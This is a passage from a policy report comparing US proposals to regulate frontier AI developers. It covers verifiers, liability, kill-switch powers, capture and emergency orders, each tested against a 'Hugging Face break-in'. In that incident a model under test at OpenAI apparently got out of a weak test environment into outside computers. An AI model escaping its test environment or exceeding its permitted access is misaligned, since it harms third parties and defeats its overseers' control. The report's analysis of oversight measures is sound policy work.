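Private verifiers would join later, if enough good ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, so that no verifier depended on the goodwill of the company it was checking. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. ARI also wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so its proposals together resemble the weak version of the argument, in which developers receive help but have binding duties.

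Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published blueprints of their own. Google's relies on voluntary audits, so it leaves out any developer that refuses one.

Another bill, published by Sen. Warner's office (2026), would enable testing of frontier models before public release and set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Testing at release is late, since the worst accidents of 2026 involved internal models. In November, two Democrats and a Republican introduced an outline of the SAFE AI Act in the House. The act would require developers to disclose how they use AI to conduct AI research autonomously.

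Each law must also define whom it covers. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead of the model, with duties that depend on features such as how much the company spends on AI research. The Hugging Face accident supports their case, because the weak test environment, the managers' misjudgment of the 5 July incident and the decision to resume testing were all features of OpenAI, not of any one model. But spending is a crude measure of danger, since a cheap model can also be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint use thresholds for both companies and models.

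Checking the proposals against the Hugging Face break-in brings out how much they differ.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Five appointed members | Taxpayers | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | Developers | Only if DHS had known in time |
| Strict liability | Courts | The developer responsible | No, the damage was too small |
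| Ball's certification | Licensed private bodies | Developers | Only if certifiers looked at internal tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department and verifiers | Developers | Probably, through reports and audits |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Taxpayers, later developers too | Yes, through examinations |

### Cost, rivals and expertise

Binding rules can be expensive to follow, and small companies usually find the expense hardest to bear. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the security rules for defence contractors as a barrier to government work. The proposals for AI mostly avoid this problem by exempting small developers, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

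Foreign competition is a more serious objection, especially to limits on release. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warned that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A developer cannot earn money from a model it may not sell, but it loses much less by reporting a break-in within 72 hours or running hacking tests on an isolated network. The objection is therefore much stronger against release limits, the measure the government has actually used, than against the reporting and testing duties that would have dealt with the accidents.

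Officials may also know too little to write good rules. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, and ARI suggests using special hiring and pay powers to attract experts. The kind of rule also matters, because an instruction to use a particular kind of test environment could soon be out of date, while a duty to keep models under test out of other people's computers would not. Liability would require the least from officials, though judges would need expert help in a negligence case.

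### Capture and political misuse

Large companies can turn regulation to their advantage by supporting standards that smaller rivals cannot meet, or by supplying so much of a regulator's information that its officials come to share their views. Just Security argued that even the voluntary programme could increase the power of both the industry and the White House.

ARI would limit how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer, rotate examiners between companies and restrict examiners' moves to jobs with developers. These measures would do more to keep inspections honest than to keep standards strict, because developers would still have the deepest technical knowledge. The risk of capture is no reason to prefer cooperative defence, whose advisory councils meet in private and also rely on the industry's knowledge.

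The events of June raised the fear that officials would use safety powers against companies they disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the export controls had less to do with the model than with a long quarrel over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The administration restricted OpenAI's new model two weeks later, so hostility to Anthropic was probably not the whole explanation. But nobody outside the administration could check, because it was intervening case by case without clear rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A developer that fears retaliation also has a strong reason to hide its accidents.

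The Commerce Department used powers it already had, so this danger would remain even if no new law passed. A statute could limit such powers. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days. The developer could challenge an order in court, and deliberately defying one would be a crime. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still impose export controls by giving a different reason.
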